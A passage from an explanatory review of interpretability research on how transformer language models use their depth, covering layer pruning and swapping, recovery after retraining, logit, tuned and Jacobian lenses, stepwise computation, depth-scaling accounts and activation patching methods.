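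Other measures had no such plateau. Next-token prediction loss rose steadily with the share of layers removed, even after healing. Any amount of pruning lowered Llama-2-70B's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems, and on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense. Accuracy still plateaued on a version of MMLU in which the model wrote out its reasoning, which is evidence that longer answers alone don't explain the damage. Gromov and colleagues suggest that shallow layers store much of a model's knowledge and that deeper layers matter for reasoning.

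One possible reason for the plateaus is that many attention heads in deeper layers contribute little. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) found that heads that attend mostly to the special token at the start of the text are concentrated in these layers, and that removing such heads hardly changes accuracy.

### Swapping layers

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, either deleted a layer or swapped two adjacent layers in GPT-2 and Pythia models with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They then compared each altered model's predictions with the original model's on text from a large general corpus. The altered models kept 72–95% of the original prediction accuracy without retraining.

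The first layer was an exception, and deleting or moving it was disastrous. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) had reported the same result for deletion. Lad and colleagues argue that the first layer works as an extension of the embedding, so every later layer relies on what it adds. Swapping the last two layers also badly damaged the Pythia models, but not GPT-2.

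In the middle of the network, swapping two neighbours did less harm than deleting one. The residual formula suggests why. If the layers' updates are $a$ and $b$, the two orders give

$$h + a(h) + b\big(h + a(h)\big) \quad\text{and}\quad h + b(h) + a\big(h + b(h)\big).$$

If two layers add updates $a$ and $b$ to the hidden state $h$, and neither update depends much on the other, running the layers in either order gives a result close to $h + a(h) + b(h)$. Deleting the first layer removes $a(h)$. A harmless swap is therefore evidence that the order of the two layers matters little, but the output may still depend on both. *Transformer Layers as Painters* (2024) compares layers to painters in its title. Two painters working on different parts of a canvas can change places without spoiling the picture, but the picture will be incomplete if one of them is absent.

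*No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026) compared swapping layers with replacement, which copies one layer's weights into another's position, so that one layer runs twice and the other not at all. Garcia measured how much each operation shifted the model's next-token probabilities, then used the results to choose layers to delete. In Qwen3-8B, deleting the layers chosen by replacement did several times as much damage as deleting those chosen by swapping. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two methods chose about equally well, even though swapping shifted the probabilities less than replacement did.

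Garcia also tested CKA as a way to choose which layer to delete. For a single deletion from Qwen3-8B, using CKA led to deleting layer 7, which raised perplexity by 9.6%, while using swapping led to deleting layer 17, which raised it by 2.5%. Readers therefore learn little from a claim that layers are equivalent unless the researcher also names the operation, such as deletion or swapping.

### Which abilities return after pruning

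Researchers knew by 2024 that pruning harmed performance on reasoning tasks more than on multiple-choice questions. But the pruned models might have lost only the ability to write long answers, or better retraining might repair the damage. Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) tested both possibilities on four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*.

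The researchers removed about a quarter of each model's layers and retrained the rest on answers written by the original model. This worked better than retraining on the answers supplied with public datasets. The table shows the percentage of its original score that each model kept when the researchers used block influence to choose which layers to remove and retrained on a general set of instructions.

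| Model | Multiple choice (seven tests) | Maths (GSM8K) | Code (HumanEval+) | Summaries (XSum) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 85.9 | 25.9 | 38.9 | 87.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90.3 | 75.8 | 63.4 | 75.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 80.5 | 32.9 | 28.3 | 86.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 82.1 | 39.5 | 50.9 | 6.6 |

The first column makes the recovery look better than it is, because guessing earns a good part of a multiple-choice score. On WinoGrande, which has two options per question, guessing would earn about 68% of Llama's original score. The averages also hide some large losses, such as the drop in Qwen's MMLU accuracy from about 74% before pruning to 40% after retraining. Llama still shows a clear contrast, since it kept 98% of its MMLU score but much less of its ability in maths and code.

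Because general instructions may have been the wrong training material, Shrestha and colleagues retrained all the weights of three pruned models on GSM8K's own training problems, with eight answers to each problem from the original model. For Qwen, they also chose which layers to remove based on the layers' effect on GSM8K. The table gives the highest accuracy each model reached on the test problems.

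| Model | Unpruned (%) | Pruned and retrained on GSM8K (%) | Correct answers in the training data (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.3 | 51.5 | 86.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.4 | 65.2 | 94.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 46.1 | 11.3 | 42.6 |

Llama had scored 0.9% and Qwen 2.1% straight after pruning, so retraining helped greatly, but a large gap remained. Poor training data may partly explain Mistral's result, but is a less plausible explanation for Llama's and Qwen's.

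Models can recover more than these scores show. Llama reached 60.1% when the researchers retrained it on general instructions instead, with the same number of layers removed. Mistral reached 28.5% after reinforcement learning on GSM8K, with seven layers removed instead of eight. Using ten times as much general training data raised Qwen's GSM8K accuracy from 29.4% to 47.9%, but lowered its scores on summaries and one of the coding tests.

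Much longer retraining may not be enough either. Shrestha and colleagues tested a public version of Llama-3.1-8B that had half its layers removed and was then trained on about 94 billion tokens. After further retraining on the original model's answers, it scored only 23.9% on GSM8K. Shrestha and colleagues do not claim that full recovery is impossible, and the pruned model's developers reported stronger results after additional stages of training.

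### Arithmetic, brackets and what "redundant" leaves out

Shrestha and colleagues deleted one layer at a time from Llama, Qwen and Mistral to find out what the pruned models had lost. Some deletions had little effect on any test, but others sharply lowered maths and code scores while barely changing the quality of summaries. The location of the sensitive layers varied between models.

GSM8K requires a model to understand a problem, plan a solution, calculate and write out the answer, so a low score doesn't show which step failed. The researchers tested calculation alone with 200 short questions such as "What is (7 + 5) - 6?", each with a single-digit answer. They checked only whether the correct digit was the model's most likely next token. Deleting certain layers near the middle of Llama sharply lowered accuracy on this test. Errors could not accumulate over such a short answer, so the deletion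 had damaged arithmetic itself.

Code gave a similar result, with Qwen's programs containing many more unbalanced parentheses after the researchers deleted layer 23. To test this directly, they wrote 200 Python expressions, each missing a final bracket of some kind, and asked the model to supply it. The next table shows accuracy (%) on both tests for Qwen with seven layers removed.

| Test | Unpruned | Pruned | Pruned and retrained |
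|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, first token only | 96 | 37 | 74 |
| Arithmetic, freely written answer | 80 | 22 | 59 |
| Supplying the missing bracket | 85 | 40 | 49.5 |

Guessing among three kinds of bracket would be right about 33% of the time, so the pruned model had lost most of this ability and regained little of it. Repetitive or rambling text can't explain all the failures. Deleting layer 24 of Mistral made its text ramble without lowering its task scores, and Qwen and Llama still wrote fluently after some of the deletions that severely damaged their maths performance.

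Arithmetic explains only part of the loss on GSM8K, however, because most of the additional errors were purely logical. Shrestha and colleagues had a language model sort 100 wrong answers from the original Qwen and 100 from the pruned and retrained one. Errors involving arithmetic rose from 15 to 28, while purely logical errors stayed almost the same, at 67 and 66. But the retrained model got about 71% of the problems wrong, compared with 11% for the original. Out of every 100 problems, purely logical errors therefore rose from about 7 to 47, and errors involving arithmetic from about 2 to 20.

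A layer that is redundant for summaries may be necessary for maths, and the reverse also happens. When the researchers removed two layers from the end of Llama and retrained it, the model kept 87% of its score on GSM8K, a maths test, but only 4% of its score on XSum, a summary test. These two layers matter more for summaries, so the differences between tasks can't be explained just by maths being a harder test that detects smaller amounts of damage. Whether a layer is redundant depends on the task, the model and what else has been removed.

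### Mismatch, replacement and use

Every layer-deletion experiment is open to the objection that deleting a layer also alters the input to all the later layers. Those layers may fail because they have never received such inputs, rather than because they lack what the deleted layer contributed.

Gromov and colleagues have good evidence that this mismatch matters. They removed the deepest layers except the last, instead of using similarity to choose which consecutive layers to remove. Even small amounts of this pruning quickly raised the loss. But after a little training on web text, the model did almost as well as one pruned using similarity. That training was probably too short to teach the model much new knowledge, so much of the original damage must have come from the mismatch where the remaining layers were joined.

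Laitenberger, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025), in *What Layers When*, also found that skipping layers can badly harm a model that wasn't trained for it. When they skipped layers for randomly chosen tokens in Llama-3.2-1B, saving 5% of the computation, its average score on written answers fell from 31.0 to 10.3. A version trained to tolerate skipping, with learned gates that chose what to skip, scored 23.5 without skipping and 23.1 with the same 5% saving. The gates may have helped by choosing less important updates to skip, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the harm came from running the model in a way it wasn't trained for.

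Retraining deals with part of this objection but raises another, because the remaining layers may learn to do what the removed layers did. Removing eight layers from Llama cut its GSM8K accuracy from 79.3% to 0.9%, so the original network depended on them. Retraining then raised accuracy to 51.5%, which shows that other layers could take over much of the removed layers' function, but not that those layers did nothing in the original network. The retrained model may also solve the problems differently, so its success is weak evidence about how the original model solved them.

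Failure to recover is also ambiguous, because the shallower network may be unable to do the task or may just not have learned it from this amount and kind of training. First-token arithmetic gives stronger evidence than GSM8K alone because it is such a simple test, but that evidence still comes from particular models and retraining methods.

Another approach is to let a model learn from the start which layers it can skip. In *Learning to Skip the Middle Layers of Transformers*, Lawson and Aitchison (2025) trained 12-layer models with gates that could bypass the middle layers for each token, citing the deletion and swapping results as their reason for choosing those layers. Without a penalty on open gates, the models learned to skip almost nothing. With a penalty they skipped more, but predicted text no better than ordinary models with fewer layers and the same estimated compute. If the middle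 layers had contributed little for many tokens, learning when to skip them should have given some advantage, though these models were small.

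## How a prediction forms across the layers

Removing a layer shows what a network can't do without it, but not what the network had computed before that layer. To follow a prediction as it forms, researchers convert the state at each layer into a ranking of possible next tokens, using a formula they call a lens. This work has led to two claims that are hard to reconcile. One is that the later half of a language model mostly refines an existing prediction. The other is that models solve some problems in a series of steps that runs almost to the last layer.

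### The logit lens, the tuned lens and the J-lens

A transformer makes its prediction by rescaling the final state, multiplying it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$ to get a score for every token, and applying softmax, which turns the scores into probabilities. The logit lens, which the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist proposed in 2020, does the same with an earlier state:

$$\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_l)\big).$$

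The logit lens gives the output the model would produce if someone deleted layer $l$ and all later layers. Reading this output as the model's prediction so far assumes that a direction in the residual stream stands for the same token at every depth. If early layers store "Paris" along one direction and the last layers store it along another, the logit lens will miss "Paris" in the early layers.

The tuned lens, from the 2023 paper *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, first passes the state through a trained matrix and adds a trained constant:

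$$\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(A_l h_l + b_l)\big).$$

Training adjusts $A_l$ and $b_l$ to bring the result as close as possible to the model's final prediction. The tuned lens is therefore a kind of linear probe whose label is the model's own output. It assumes that a linear map can convert a state into the final layer's coordinates, and like any probe, it may pick up information that later layers don't use.

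Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a third method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens. They work at Anthropic and tested it mainly on the company's Claude models. Instead of training a map, they measure how small changes to the state at layer $l$ alter the final state. The Jacobian is the matrix of these effects, and they average it over many texts:

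$$J_l = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\mathrm{final},t'}}{\partial h_{l,t}}\right], \qquad \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_l h_l)\big).$$

Here $t$ is the token position of the change, and $t'$ is the same position or any later one. The average covers all such pairs in 1,000 prompts. Setting $J_l$ to the identity matrix gives the logit lens.

The J-lens averages a direction's effect over many texts to keep its general effect and remove effects specific to one prompt. On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a direction that stands for spiders pushes the model towards "8", but across a thousand unrelated texts it mostly pushes the model towards "spider". Averaging therefore lets the lens identify a concept that the model uses but never writes. The method assumes that the effect of a small change also holds for the state as a whole, and that a direction's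 average effect is a good guide to what it stands for in the text at hand. The lens can identify only concepts that have their own token, so "blackmail" appeared as "black" in one test.

The lenses can disagree sharply. Gurnee and colleagues compared them on a question that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could answer with "red" only by way of Mars. The J-lens returned "color", then "Mars", then "red" as depth increased. The logit lens also picked up "Mars" and "red", but gave meaningless fragments before 58% of the model's depth. The tuned lens gave "red" from 38% onwards, skipping the intermediate step. On each of six sets of prompts with known intermediate concepts, the J-lens found the concept most reliably, though its lead over the logit lens was modest on two of them. But the tuned lens predicted the model's next token best at every depth, and the J-lens did worst through most of the network.

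In roughly the first third of the network, nearly all of the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came from the constant $b_l$, which is the same for every input. The tuned lens may therefore do better in these layers only because it has learned which tokens are common, even if the model has not yet begun to predict the next token for a particular input.

An independent reimplementation of the J-lens performed worse than the logit lens on two versions of GPT-2, with 124 million and 355 million parameters. The test measured how highly each lens ranked the token that the model finally chose. The J-lens did worse at all 11 layers tested in the smaller model and at 22 of 23 in the larger one, with a near tie at the remaining layer. Fitting it on 150 passages instead of 30 made no real difference.

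Gurnee and colleagues had also found, in an earlier comparison, that the J-lens was worst at predicting the next token, which they attribute to its purpose of exposing intermediate concepts. That comparison answers the criticism about next-token prediction. It does not explain why the J-lens was also outperformed on tokens further ahead in the GPT-2 test, where a lens averaged over later positions should have an advantage. GPT-2 may be an unfavourable case, since the logit lens works unusually well on it, and Gurnee and colleagues leave open whether small models have the structure they found in large ones. The test did not cover intermediate concepts, so it bears more on how widely the J-lens works than on the results reported for Claude.

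### What the later layers contribute

*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) combines the logit lens with several more direct measurements. Most of its experiments used Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, and ten maths problems from GSM8K.

They first measured the size of each layer's update relative to the state it joins, $\lVert f_l(h_l)\rVert / \lVert h_l\rVert$. This ratio was fairly steady through the first half of the network, dropped sharply around the middle, and rose again in the last few layers. Some decline is expected because the running sum grows. If all updates were equally long and at right angles to one another, the ratio after $l$ layers would be $1/\sqrt{l}$. But that would lower it only gradually, from 0.16 at layer 40 to 0.11 at layer 80, so the growth of the running sum can't fully explain the sharp drop.

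The direction of the updates changed at about the same depth. Apart from an early stretch, updates in the first half of the network tended to point against the existing state, which suggests that they were erasing part of it. Updates in the second half tended to point along the existing state, strengthening it. Csordás and colleagues treat this as only a rough indicator, because a layer that erases one feature while writing another would look like one that only erases.

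Neither measurement shows whether any layer relies on another. For that, they skipped layers one at a time:

1. Run a prompt normally and record every layer's update.
2. Run it again with layer $s$ skipped.
3. For each later layer $l$, compute the relative change in its update, $\lVert f_l(h'_l) - f_l(h_l)\rVert / \lVert f_l(h_l)\rVert$, where $h'_l$ is the altered state.
4. Keep the largest change over all tokens and prompts, so that a layer that matters only occasionally still registers.

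Skipping a layer in the first half considerably changed many of the later layers' updates. Skipping one in the second half had little effect on the layers after it, but changed the model's output probabilities about as much as skipping an earlier layer did. The late layers therefore matter for the current prediction, but each seems to contribute largely independently of the others.

In a variant of the experiment, Csordás and colleagues isolated a layer's effect on later tokens from its effect on the current one. They picked a position in the text, skipped the layer only up to that position, and measured changes only after it. Layers in the second half now had almost no effect, except for a few near the very top.

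The architecture accounts for part of this. A later token can read an earlier token's state only through attention in subsequent layers, so the last layer's update can never reach later tokens. But this doesn't fully explain why the effect had already faded by layer 45, when later tokens could still read an update in the 35 remaining layers. The test also misses one kind of influence because the text was the same in both runs. In ordinary use, the late layers help determine which word the model writes, and every later token can read that word.

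Logit lens results are consistent with this. The lens's predictions began to approach the model's final predictions at about the depth where layers stopped affecting later tokens. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half of the network mainly refines the probabilities for the current token and computes few results for use elsewhere.

### Do harder problems use more depth?

A transformer has no loops within a single pass, so if it solves a problem in steps, each step must happen in a later layer than the steps it depends on. It should then use later layers for problems with more steps. Csordás and colleagues tested this in two ways.

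The first test erased a single token's state at a chosen layer, by replacing it with an average state, to see whether the answer changed. In Llama 3.1 8B, all the numbers in a multi-step calculation mattered until about the middle of the network and hardly at all afterwards, although one would expect the numbers needed for the last step to matter until later layers than those needed for the first. The results were less clear for questions that chain two facts, but erasing a state in the second half of the network again had little effect.

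The second was a depth score, the average layer number weighted by each layer's influence $e_l$ on later tokens:

$$d = \frac{\sum_l l\, e_l}{\sum_l e_l}.$$

For example, a four-layer model with influences 4, 3, 2 and 1 has a score of 2, and reversing the influences raises it to 3. Csordás and colleagues computed the score for competition maths problems at several levels of difficulty and for questions that chain different numbers of facts, with 20 examples of each kind. The score did not rise with difficulty or with the number of facts. They infer that the models apply the same fixed amount of computation to every problem, rather than splitting it into parts, solving the parts and combining the results.

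The J-lens results seem to show a model working through the steps of a calculation in successive layers, which Csordás and colleagues could not find. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", which requires the intermediate results 21 and 42 before the answer, 49. In the J-lens ranking at the last token, 21 came first at about 71% of the model's depth, 42 about eight percentage points later, and 49 only in the final layers. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the research, gives a similar example in which Claude worked out $3^2 - 2$ while copying an unrelated sentence. "Nine" appeared first, and "seven" appeared at later layers.

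A lens could return these numbers even if the model never used them, so the researchers also intervened. They shifted the state at one layer by the average difference between states on prompts where the first result was 21 and states on prompts where it was another number. This changed the answer at around 71% of depth, but not earlier or later. The corresponding shift for the second result worked at around 79% of depth, and the one for the answer worked in the last few layers.

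A further experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 gives stronger evidence because it substituted the same number for each intermediate result in turn. Replacing 21 with 63 made 133 the model's top answer, which is $63 \times 2 + 7$. Replacing 42 with 63 made it 70, which is $63 + 7$. In both cases the model applied the remaining operations to the new number, as it should if it computes in steps. The method also worked on 50 questions that chain two facts. Swapping the unstated middle concept for another produced the matching new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

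The measurements don't contradict each other. A model could compute in steps on a fixed timetable, finishing in the last layers whether the problem needs one step or three, and its average depth would then not rise with difficulty. The depth score also measures this kind of computation poorly, because it counts only influence on later tokens. The numbers 21, 42 and 49 appeared at the last token of the prompt, just before the answer, and a calculation done entirely at that token adds nothing to the score. Erasing the state of a number in the prompt has a related limitation. It shows when other positions stop reading that number, which may be well before they finish computing with it.

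The size of the signal may also explain the difference. Csordás and colleagues measured how much a layer's update changed relative to its length. The content the J-lens picks out never accounted for more than 10% of the variance in Claude's activations. A small signal can determine the answer without much affecting the length of any vector, as the faint but essential feature in Lampinen and colleagues' network did.

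The Claude results show that at least some language models solve some problems by combining partial results, which contradicts the broader inference that language models don't work this way. Whether Llama does is less certain. In Sonnet 4.5, the final addition drew strongly on the "7" in the prompt in late layers, while in Llama 3.1 8B none of the numbers in the prompt mattered much past the middle layers. This may be a real difference between the models. To settle the question, someone would have to apply both sets of methods to one model and vary the number of steps.

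### Three accounts of what extra layers do

If a fixed timetable is enough, it is unclear why deeper models perform better. To investigate this, Csordás and colleagues trained linear maps to predict the states of a 48-layer Qwen model from those of a 28-layer one. Each layer of the deeper model was easiest to predict from the layer at the same relative depth in the smaller model. They take this to mean that the deeper model stretches the same computation over more layers. The match shows that both models go through similar stages in the same order, but the deeper model could still be computing something new in the part of its states that the maps failed to predict.

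*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues, 2026) compares three accounts of how a model might use additional layers. Each makes a prediction about the model's updates, and two also predict how its loss (prediction error) falls as the number of layers, $\ell$, grows.

| Account | What an added layer does | How the updates should look | How the depth-related loss should fall |
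|---|---|---|---|
| Composition | Builds a more abstract feature out of earlier ones | Simple inputs stop changing early | Depends on the data |
| Smooth refinement | Shortens the steps along a single smooth path | Neighbouring updates point in similar directions | As $1/\ell^3$ after full training |
| Averaging | Adds another rough estimate of the same change | Updates are similar in size, and neighbours look nearly unrelated | As $1/\ell$ |

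The exponents come from adding up the layers' errors. Under averaging, each of $\ell$ layers contributes an error of about $1/\ell$. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, so the total grows only with the square root of their number, which gives $\sqrt{\ell} \times 1/\ell = 1/\sqrt{\ell}$. Near its minimum, the loss depends on the square of this total, so it falls as $1/\ell$. Under smooth refinement, the error comes from approximating a curve by straight steps, and each step contributes about $1/\ell^2$. The same reasoning then gives a total error of $1/\ell^{3/2}$ and a loss of $1/\ell^3$. If these errors were all in the same direction, the total would be $1/\ell$ and the loss would fall as $1/\ell^2$.

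Layers can do the same job even when their updates look nearly unrelated. Suppose that every update is the sum of the same useful vector, of length 1, and an error of length 3, and that the errors are orthogonal to the useful vector and to each other. The cosine similarity of any two updates is then $1/(1+9) = 0.1$, which puts them about 84 degrees apart. Yet averaging 24 of them leaves a squared error of $9/24$, and averaging 48 leaves $9/48$, so doubling the depth halves the squared error.

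Liu and colleagues first measured how far each layer turns the state in the Pythia language models. In the 410-million-parameter model, the first and last layers turned it by almost 90 degrees, and the layers in between turned it by much smaller, fairly even amounts. This held for 99.6% of tokens. The states of the rest stopped changing early, as composition predicts for simple inputs, but the ones the researchers checked were the first tokens of documents, which are a special case in many models. In deeper Pythia models, each middle layer turned the state less on average, roughly in inverse proportion to depth. Updates from neighbouring layers were only weakly related, which counts against smooth refinement.

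They then estimated how loss depends on depth. They assumed that it is a sum of separate terms for width $m$, depth $\ell$ and amount of training data $D$, plus a part that no model can remove:

$$\text{loss} = E + a\,m^{-\alpha_m} + b\,\ell^{-\alpha_\ell} + c\,D^{-\alpha_D}.$$

They fitted this to about 200 data points that other researchers had reconstructed from DeepMind's Chinchilla models. The fitted depth exponent $\alpha_\ell$ was 1.2 ± 0.3, which agrees with the value of 1 expected from averaging. It differs from 3 by six times the stated uncertainty, but from 2 by less than three times the uncertainty. The formula's average error was only 0.4%. However, the formula has seven adjustable numbers and its form is an assumption, so the close match is only moderate support for the depth term.

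Since this kind of fit can't identify the mechanism, Liu and colleagues also trained toy networks on a task they controlled. A "teacher" network with 128 residual layers and random weights turned random inputs into probabilities, and "student" networks with 6 to 48 layers learned to imitate it. In one version, all the teacher's layers had the same weights, so the state followed a smooth path. In the other, each layer had its own random weights, and the state moved more like a random walk.

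With the random walk, the students' depth exponent stayed close to 1, and their updates, like Pythia's, were roughly equal in size within a network, smaller in deeper networks, and nearly at right angles to their neighbours. With the smooth path, the exponent was near 3 when training had converged, but near 1 early in training or when the teacher's probabilities were sharply peaked, which slowed learning. An exponent of about 1 could therefore also come from smooth refinement in a network that had not finished training. The weak relation between neighbouring updates favours averaging, though Liu and colleagues acknowledge that some other mechanism might produce both results.

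Averaging would help explain why deleting one layer from a deep model often does little harm, since the remaining layers still give nearly the same average. But averaging can't be all that happens. Shrestha and colleagues found that deleting certain single layers sharply lowered accuracy on one-digit arithmetic, which would be surprising if all the middle layers were interchangeable. Liu and colleagues allow for this by suggesting that layers may form groups that do different work, with averaging inside each group. In Pythia-12b, for example, an early group of layers seemed to gather information about the Space Needle, and a later one to extract "Seattle". A model organised like this could go through 21, 42 and 49 in order and still use most of its additional layers to make each stage more precise.

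### How far the pattern holds

*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) applied Csordás and colleagues' methods to Qwen2.5 models of four sizes. It also proposed three ways to locate the layer where the model shifts from computation to refinement. The first finds where updates start to point along the state instead of against it. The other two use the logit lens. One finds where the difference between the lens's prediction and the final prediction falls below half its maximum, and the other finds where the overlap between their top five tokens first exceeds 0.3. The table gives each point as a fraction of total depth, for instruction-trained models on GSM8K.

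| Model | Layers | Updates reinforce the state | Difference halved | Top tokens overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 28 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| 7B | 28 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| 14B | 48 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| 32B | 64 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

The values in the first column of fractions are similar, so larger models seem to divide their depth in much the same proportions as smaller ones. But the values within each row differ a good deal. In the 14B model, the supposed refinement phase takes up 31% of the layers by one measure and 4% by another. A statement that a model "uses 70% of its depth" therefore means little unless it specifies the measure. Hu, Zhou and Zhang themselves describe the logit-lens measures as somewhat unstable. For one 1.5B model, the halfway point fell at 0.07 on GSM8K but at 0.75 and 0.89 on two other tests.

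The transition did not consistently move later as tasks got harder, from everyday common sense through school maths to competition maths. Versions of Qwen trained to imitate the long written-out reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 also showed no overall increase in depth use. Hu, Zhou and Zhang suggest that such models improve by reasoning over more tokens rather than by computing more deeply at each one. Gurnee and colleagues found evidence consistent with this in Sonnet 4.5. Removing the concepts most active in the J-lens hurt the model's maths performance much less when it could write out its working.

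Protein language models, which learn from sequences of amino acids, show a similar pattern. In *From Words to Amino Acids*, Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026) studied 26 of these models from seven families. Many of them fill in masked positions anywhere in a sequence, so they have no "later tokens" in the usual sense. For these models, the researchers skipped a layer at some positions and measured the effect at masked positions where the layer still ran. Late layers generally had little effect, and in the ESM2 family this pattern grew stronger as the models grew from 35 million to 15 billion parameters.

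ESM3, which also learns from protein structure, was an exception, as the layers with the least effect were mainly its earliest ones. ProGen3, which activates only some of its weights for each token, followed the general pattern but did not show it more strongly at larger sizes. In the larger ESM2 models, agreement between the tuned lens's top prediction and the model's final one rose most in the last few layers. Those layers were therefore still changing which amino acid ranked first, rather than only refining the prediction.

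Training can change the pattern. Csordás and colleagues trained small models from scratch on maths problems and examined four examples. All the small models used more depth for later steps of a calculation, but a Llama model that they had only fine-tuned on such problems mostly did not. The effect was stronger in models that were not trained to predict the questions, which are largely unpredictable, and in models that reuse the same layers several times.

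In *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025) started with a shallow network and, at intervals during training, inserted four more layers in the middle, copied from existing layers. They compared two versions of this method with ordinary training, using models with 1.7 billion parameters. The grown models had higher depth scores on both maths problems and chained facts. On a task that involves tracking variables, the ordinary model came close to its final accuracy by layer 18, while the grown models kept improving up to the last layer. The grown models predicted text about as well as the ordinary model but did better on maths word problems, scoring 16.1 and 18.6 against 13.8.

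A model can also reason better without using its late layers more. Kapl and colleagues trained models with LayerNorm-Scaling, a method other researchers designed to make deep layers more useful. The method lowered the models' depth score, but the larger model scored 44.4 on a set of simple reasoning tasks, compared with 34.8 under ordinary training. That model did worse on maths word problems.

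## Changing activations inside the network, and how other parts compensate

When researchers replaced 21 with 63 inside Claude, its answer changed to the correct one for 63. This is stronger evidence that Claude used the number than a lens reading alone. Such interventions are the most direct test of what a network uses, but they are easy to misread because the result depends on what replaces the activation and later layers respond to the change. Researchers can therefore see almost no effect from changing a component that matters, or a large effect from changing a direction that the network may not ordinarily use.

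### Activation patching and the indirect effect

To find which components supply a landmark's location, Heimersheim and Nanda suggest running the model on "The Louvre is in", storing one component's activation, and inserting it while the model runs on "The Colosseum is in". If the output shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", the component carries information about the landmark.

Let $x_b$ be the base prompt (the Colosseum), $x_s$ the source prompt (the Louvre), and $a_c(x)$ the activation of component $c$ on prompt $x$. Let $y$ be the model's score for "Paris" minus its score for "Rome". The effect of the patch is

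$$\mathrm{IE}_c = y\big(x_b;\ a_c \leftarrow a_c(x_s)\big) - y(x_b).$$

This is the indirect effect of the input through $c$, because the change of prompt affects the output only through $c$. The total effect, $T = y(x_s) - y(x_b)$, is the effect of changing the whole prompt. For example, if $y$ is −4 for the Colosseum and +4 for the Louvre, the total effect is 8, and a patch that raises $y$ to −1 has an indirect effect of 3. Patching the complete state at a layer gives $T$ exactly, as in the Canberra experiment.

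The choice of prompts determines which components patching can identify. Both prompts here are in English and ask for a place, so a component that only recognises the language or the type of answer behaves the same way on both. Patching it doesn't change the output, even if the model couldn't answer without it. To find the component that handles language, a researcher could instead patch in the activation from an Italian sentence about the Colosseum.

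A patch normally affects every later component that reads the altered activation. In a variant called path patching, researchers let the change reach only one of those components. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that this can distinguish two cases that look identical under ordinary patching. In one, component A affects the output only through component B. In the other, A affects the output directly, while B reads A and amplifies or dampens the same signal.

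Ablation uses the same operation but aims to remove information instead of substituting a particular alternative.

### Damaging a clean run and repairing a damaged one

Researchers can patch in either direction, inserting a corrupted activation into a clean run (noising) or a clean activation into a corrupted run (denoising). Noising tests necessity and denoising tests sufficiency, as described earlier, and they give different results when components work together. Suppose components A and B both feed into C, which produces the output.

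| Circuit | Damage A in a clean run | Repair A in a corrupted run |
|---|---|---|
| Backup: C needs A or B | No change | Output returns |
| Joint: C needs A and B | Output fails | No change |

In a backup pair, either component is enough, as in a logical OR or $\max(a, b)$, so damaging components one at a time misses the pair. A joint pair needs both components, as in a logical AND or $\min(a, b)$, so repairing them one at a time misses it. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) therefore proposes searching for circuits both by damaging components and by repairing them, then combining the results.

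A repair experiment can also miss part of a circuit. In Heimersheim and Nanda's "Nobel Peace Prize" example, restoring two connections brings back the word "Prize". But if the researcher starts from a clean run and damages everything else, three connections must stay intact for the answer to survive. All the necessary information passes through the two restored connections, but the circuit also includes what comes after them.

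### What replaces the activation

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) describes three common choices of replacement value for an activation: zero, the average over a dataset, and the value from another input. It cites the argument that zeros and averages take a model too far from activations it could produce. Heimersheim and Nanda also prefer values from other inputs, and point out that zero has no special meaning for most activations.

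Suppose a neuron has the value 5 on true statements and 3 on false ones, and later layers use the difference. A researcher "ablates" the neuron while the model reads a true statement.

| Replacement | New value | What later layers receive |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | A stronger "false" signal than any false statement gives |
| Average over equal numbers of true and false statements | 4 | No signal either way |
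| Value from a false statement | 3 | An ordinary "false" signal |
| Value from another true statement | 5 | The original signal |

These four experiments could all appear in papers as removing the neuron, but only the second removes its signal about truth.

The replacement also affects the length of the residual stream. The final normalisation divides by this length, so shortening the residual stream scales up everything that remains in it. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated one attention head in Pythia-160M on the 2% of tokens where it most directly supported the correct next token. The residual stream got shorter on 91% of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with activations from other text, 99% with average activations and 100% with zeros. For another head in the same model, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's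 score even though the head had been supporting that token.

### When part of a state has more effect than the whole

Researchers often want to know which direction in a component's activations carries a feature. They can patch only that direction. If $v$ is a vector of length 1, and $h_b$ and $h_s$ are the activations on the base and source prompts, the patched activation is

$$h_b + \big(v^\top h_s - v^\top h_b\big)\,v.$$

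This replaces the part of $h_b$ along $v$ and leaves the rest unchanged. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that such a patch can change the output as intended even if the component does not contribute to the original behaviour.

For example, suppose a layer has two numbers. The first varies between prompts, but later layers use only the second, which is always 0.

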